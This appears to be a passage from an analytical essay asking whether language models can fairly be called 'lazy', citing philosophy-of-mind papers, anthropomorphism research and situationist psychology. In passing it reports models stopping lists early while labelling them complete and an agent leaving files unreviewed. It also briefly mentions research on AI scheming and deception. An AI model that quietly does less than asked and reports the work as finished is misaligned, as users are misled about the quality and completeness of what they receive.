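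In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) set a higher standard for saying that a model has beliefs, desires and intentions, looking for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. These conditions come in degrees, and Goldstein and Levinstein accept that even a Roomba robot vacuum may meet some of them to some extent.

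By this standard, a lazy model would have to represent something like the amount of work remaining and stop because of it. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a theory on which what an internal state represents depends on why evolution kept it. For example, toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and it survived because it helped them catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects weights in a comparable way. If a length penalty favoured an internal state because that state tracked the remaining work and ended long jobs, there would be a fair case that the model represents how much work is left.

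They also mention evidence that would count against a model having a single aversion to work. Some researchers think that a model trained on the board game Othello chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few principles, which may make psychological explanations fit its behaviour less well. Unfinished work could similarly come from separate habits, such as leaving lists or refactoring incomplete or, in o3-mini's case, refusing very long texts.

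### Which parts of laziness a model could have

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend some mental attributions to models against two common objections. One is that a model doesn't have an ability if it fails when the task changes slightly, like a student who passes only her own tutor's arithmetic tests. They reply that people also fail in odd places. Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", although it was Noah's ark, and we don't conclude from this that they can't understand questions.

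The other objection is that a model's training or mechanism already explains its behaviour, so beliefs and desires are superfluous. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this works only if the two kinds of explanation compete and the mechanical one is better. An account of someone's neurons doesn't usually compete with an account of what she wanted. Similarly, "it predicts the next token" is compatible with "it is lazy". Next-token prediction also doesn't explain why a model wrote a short list, because it fits a complete list just as well.

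A length prior and an output cap are more serious rival explanations. Each predicts which changes will bring back the missing entries, so either could explain the omissions better than laziness does.

Grzankowski and colleagues settle on a view they call modest inflationism. They think it can be legitimate to attribute a mental state to a model if the model satisfies a plausible and undemanding account of that state. On one such account, a desire is an internal state that has a certain content and plays the right part in causing behaviour. They urge more caution about consciousness and moral agency, which seem to require a much more integrated mind.

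Laziness combines a tendency to choose less work with a reluctance to work. The tendency is easier to attribute to a model. If some internal state regularly led a model to choose less work when the result would be the same, that state could be a desire in a minimal sense, and a length penalty might produce one. Reluctance usually involves more than this. A reluctant translator, for example, dislikes doing the job.

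Felt effort requires consciousness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 survey in which about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious, while 82% rejected or leaned against it. In a more recent survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, but 25% that they would exist by 2034.

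Blame requires moral agency, which Freire and colleagues define as the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for one's conduct. To be at fault for stopping at entry 12, a model would have to be able to recognise that the user had a claim on its help and act on that. A model might conceivably have this ability without feeling anything, but a short list is not evidence that it does.

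It is unclear whether a model's tendency to minimize work counts as laziness if the model doesn't mind effort. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a similar difficulty about belief. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe, and philosophers can disagree about whether this discomfort is essential to belief or just common in humans. Minding effort could likewise be essential to laziness or just common in lazy humans. The answer is partly a choice about words, but people who call a model lazy should be clear about which sense they mean. A model that is lazy only in the sense that it tends to minimize work should choose the shorter of two adequate methods, but there is no reason to expect it to tire or feel ashamed.

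### A lazy character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, keep the ordinary vocabulary but apply it to a character the model plays. The character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the underlying model, which they call a simulator, has none of its own. Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes that this framing lets people use human terms "with a degree of impunity".

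On this account, a model that translates 12 entries and adds "and so on" is playing someone who would write that, perhaps a textbook author giving a few examples. If the user regenerates the answer and gets all 40, the model has played someone more thorough. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object but hasn't necessarily settled on one. If the player regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, there may have been no fact about whether the translator was lazy until the answer was under way.

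The system prompt sets the model's initial role, and the conversation can extend or replace it. A user who keeps calling the model lazy may therefore be giving it the role of a lazy assistant, which would apologize and produce another short list. Telling the model to act as a meticulous translator should work better. But Gauthier's prompts about being tireless and diligent helped GPT-4 Turbo much less than a new file format did, so changing the role isn't always the best remedy.

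Shanahan and colleagues concentrated on base models, before any reinforcement learning, but a length penalty in that later training could give a model a habit that persists in every role. A user could check by asking the model for the same list as a pirate, a court clerk and several other characters. If they all stop near the twelfth entry, the habit probably belongs to the model. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between model and role matters less when a model can act on the world. For example, an agent that is only playing a careless reviewer still leaves 69 files unopened.

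*What are large language models doing?* (2024), by the philosopher Keith Frankish, examines whether models act on beliefs and desires. According to Jessica Hullman, in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, Frankish attributes only one desire to them, to play the game of human-like chat, which they have because of their training. On this view, a short list would be a bad move in the game, not a sign that the model wanted to save effort. Frankish argues, in part, that people's other behaviour supports what they say about their desires, whereas a chatbot produces only words. This is less true of coding agents, because the log of what an agent opened and changed is evidence beyond its own statements.

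### Names that assume too much

Computer scientists argued about such words long before chatbots. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised researchers who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and recommended a label like "G0034" instead. The researcher would then have to convince people that G0034 did some part of what we call understanding. Melanie Mitchell quotes the passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

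A user can do the same with "laziness". Suppose she gives the name G0034 to whatever made the model stop at 12. She knows that G0034 ends some lists early. She doesn't yet know whether it responds to rewards, depends on how much work is left or affects essays. The word "lazy" would have led her to assume that it does all three.

Mitchell argues that such words can mislead the public and influence how experts think about their own systems, even if they are meant only as shorthand. She also criticises naming tests after the skills researchers hope they measure. LazyBench, a set of questions about pictures, has a related problem.

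In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) think this ambiguity can benefit companies and researchers. They coined "glosslighting" for using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, so that audiences make the human associations and the speaker can deny having meant them. Scare quotes are one way to do this. When OpenAI announced a model that would reduce "laziness", the quotation marks let the company acknowledge the complaint without committing to any explanation of the cause.

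But "lazy" is an awkward example of hype, because users chose the word and meant it as an insult. Calling a model lazy does credit it with the ability to do the job, which would be too generous if the model could not have followed all the instructions at once.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, takes a more moderate view. It accepts that mental terms can be part of a reasonable description but recommends caution where experiments haven't established what the term implies. Deception, for instance, implies keeping an accurate picture of the facts while giving someone else a false one. By the same standard, calling a model lazy would require evidence that it could have finished the task but held back because of the work involved.

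### Can one instruction remove a character trait?

GPT-4o wrote about three times as much after Ma and Liu told it to be exhaustive. If the instruction made the difference, the shortfall doesn't seem to be part of the model's character, because a single instruction wouldn't cure a person of laziness.

Situationist psychologists have argued that human character is also less stable than we suppose. Walter Mischel concluded in 1968 that the correlation between people's behaviour in one situation and their behaviour in another is rarely much above 0.3. In an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973), theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris later used findings like these to question whether people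 have broad traits such as honesty or courage.

If a few minutes' delay can make a future priest walk past someone in need, a model's sensitivity to its prompt doesn't show that it has no traits. But people's sensitivity to circumstances can also be used to argue that they have no traits. If that argument succeeds completely, we should stop calling translators lazy, and it gives us no reason to start calling models lazy.

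Low correlations between single occasions are also compatible with strong overall tendencies, as the psychologist Seymour Epstein pointed out in 1979. If any two occasions correlate at *r*, the averages of two sets of *n* occasions correlate at *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.3 and *n* = 20, that is 6/6.7, or about 0.9. Someone who seems unpredictable from one day to the next can therefore be reliably lazier than her colleagues over a few months. Researchers could test for this in models by measuring how much work many of them leave out on two sets of 20 varied jobs. If the models that left out the most in one set also did so in the other, that would be evidence of a broad tendency.

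Doris does accept narrow traits, such as being brave in one particular kind of danger. GPT-4o could have a narrow trait of writing short analyses unless firmly told to write long ones. But people usually use "lazy" to mean a much broader trait, one expected to carry over from one kind of work to another.

An instruction may also hide a tendency without removing it, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it survives a fall. Ma and Liu's instruction didn't change GPT-4o's weights, so the model would presumably have written short analyses again for the next user who left out the instruction. In this respect, the tendency is more stable than most human habits, because a model with the same weights, prompt and settings has the same chance of stopping early every time.

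A model that gives a short list does not seem to resist completing it when told to. A lazy translator who has to complete all 40 entries may do so grudgingly and save effort on anything the instruction doesn't cover, for example by leaving out the usage notes. A user could check whether a model does this too. If it finishes the list but becomes careless about everything the instruction didn't mention, it may have a more general tendency to do less, though the carelessness could also arise because models often do worse when they have more to keep track of. If nothing else suffers, the short list was probably just a default, like a printer that prints on one side of the paper until someone changes the setting.

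### Complaints and responsibility

Most people who call a model lazy want a short word that others will understand, and are not defending a theory of mind. The word works well enough that when users complained of laziness in 2023, OpenAI knew roughly what to look into. Hullman quotes McCarthy's 1983 view that human terms are appropriate when they express something "that cannot as conveniently be said some other way".

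Such terms would also be hard to give up. *AnthroScore* (2024), a study of how researchers write about language models, describes a double bind in which human metaphors encourage misconceptions, but developers build these systems so that people have to address them in human terms. For example, prompts such as "Think step-by-step" improve results on many tasks.

Hullman doubts that people notice when they slip from speaking "as if" a machine had a mind to believing that it does. McCarthy was mostly concerned with debugging programs that nobody would mistake for people, and even he was wary of giving machines emotions. The word "lazy" makes the slip Hullman describes easy, because it can refer to either a tendency to do less or a dislike of work.

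Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) raise a political objection in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*. They wrote it for EPIC, an American advocacy group that wants to make developers liable for harm from chatbots. They argue that describing a product in human terms makes it seem responsible for its own faults and draws attention away from the company that made it. They recommend describing outputs instead, as in "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" rather than "The chatbot changed its mind".

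The complaints about laziness only partly support this objection, since many users who called a model lazy also suspected the company behind it. The users who blamed Claude's personality fit the objection better. Nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether the word "lazy" changes whom people blame. Researchers could describe the same failure to one group as a lazy model and to another as a product that returned 12 of 40 entries, then ask each group who should fix it.

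Williams and Tobin-Miyaji also deny that these systems understand or intend anything, but their point about responsibility doesn't depend on that. If a dog bites the postman, we hold its owner responsible even if the dog wanted to bite him. So even if a model had a desire, in some minimal sense, to do less work, the company that trained it would still be responsible for the missing entries.

If the junior translator stops at 12, her agency can fairly put some of the blame on her, since she could have said the job was too long or done it all. A model's developer has no such employee to blame. It chose the length penalty, the default effort setting and often the system prompt, though another company may have added instructions, as Cursor did. For a user who wants the fault fixed, "it returned 12 of 40 entries and labelled the response complete" is also a more useful complaint than "it's lazy",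 because an engineer can try to reproduce it.
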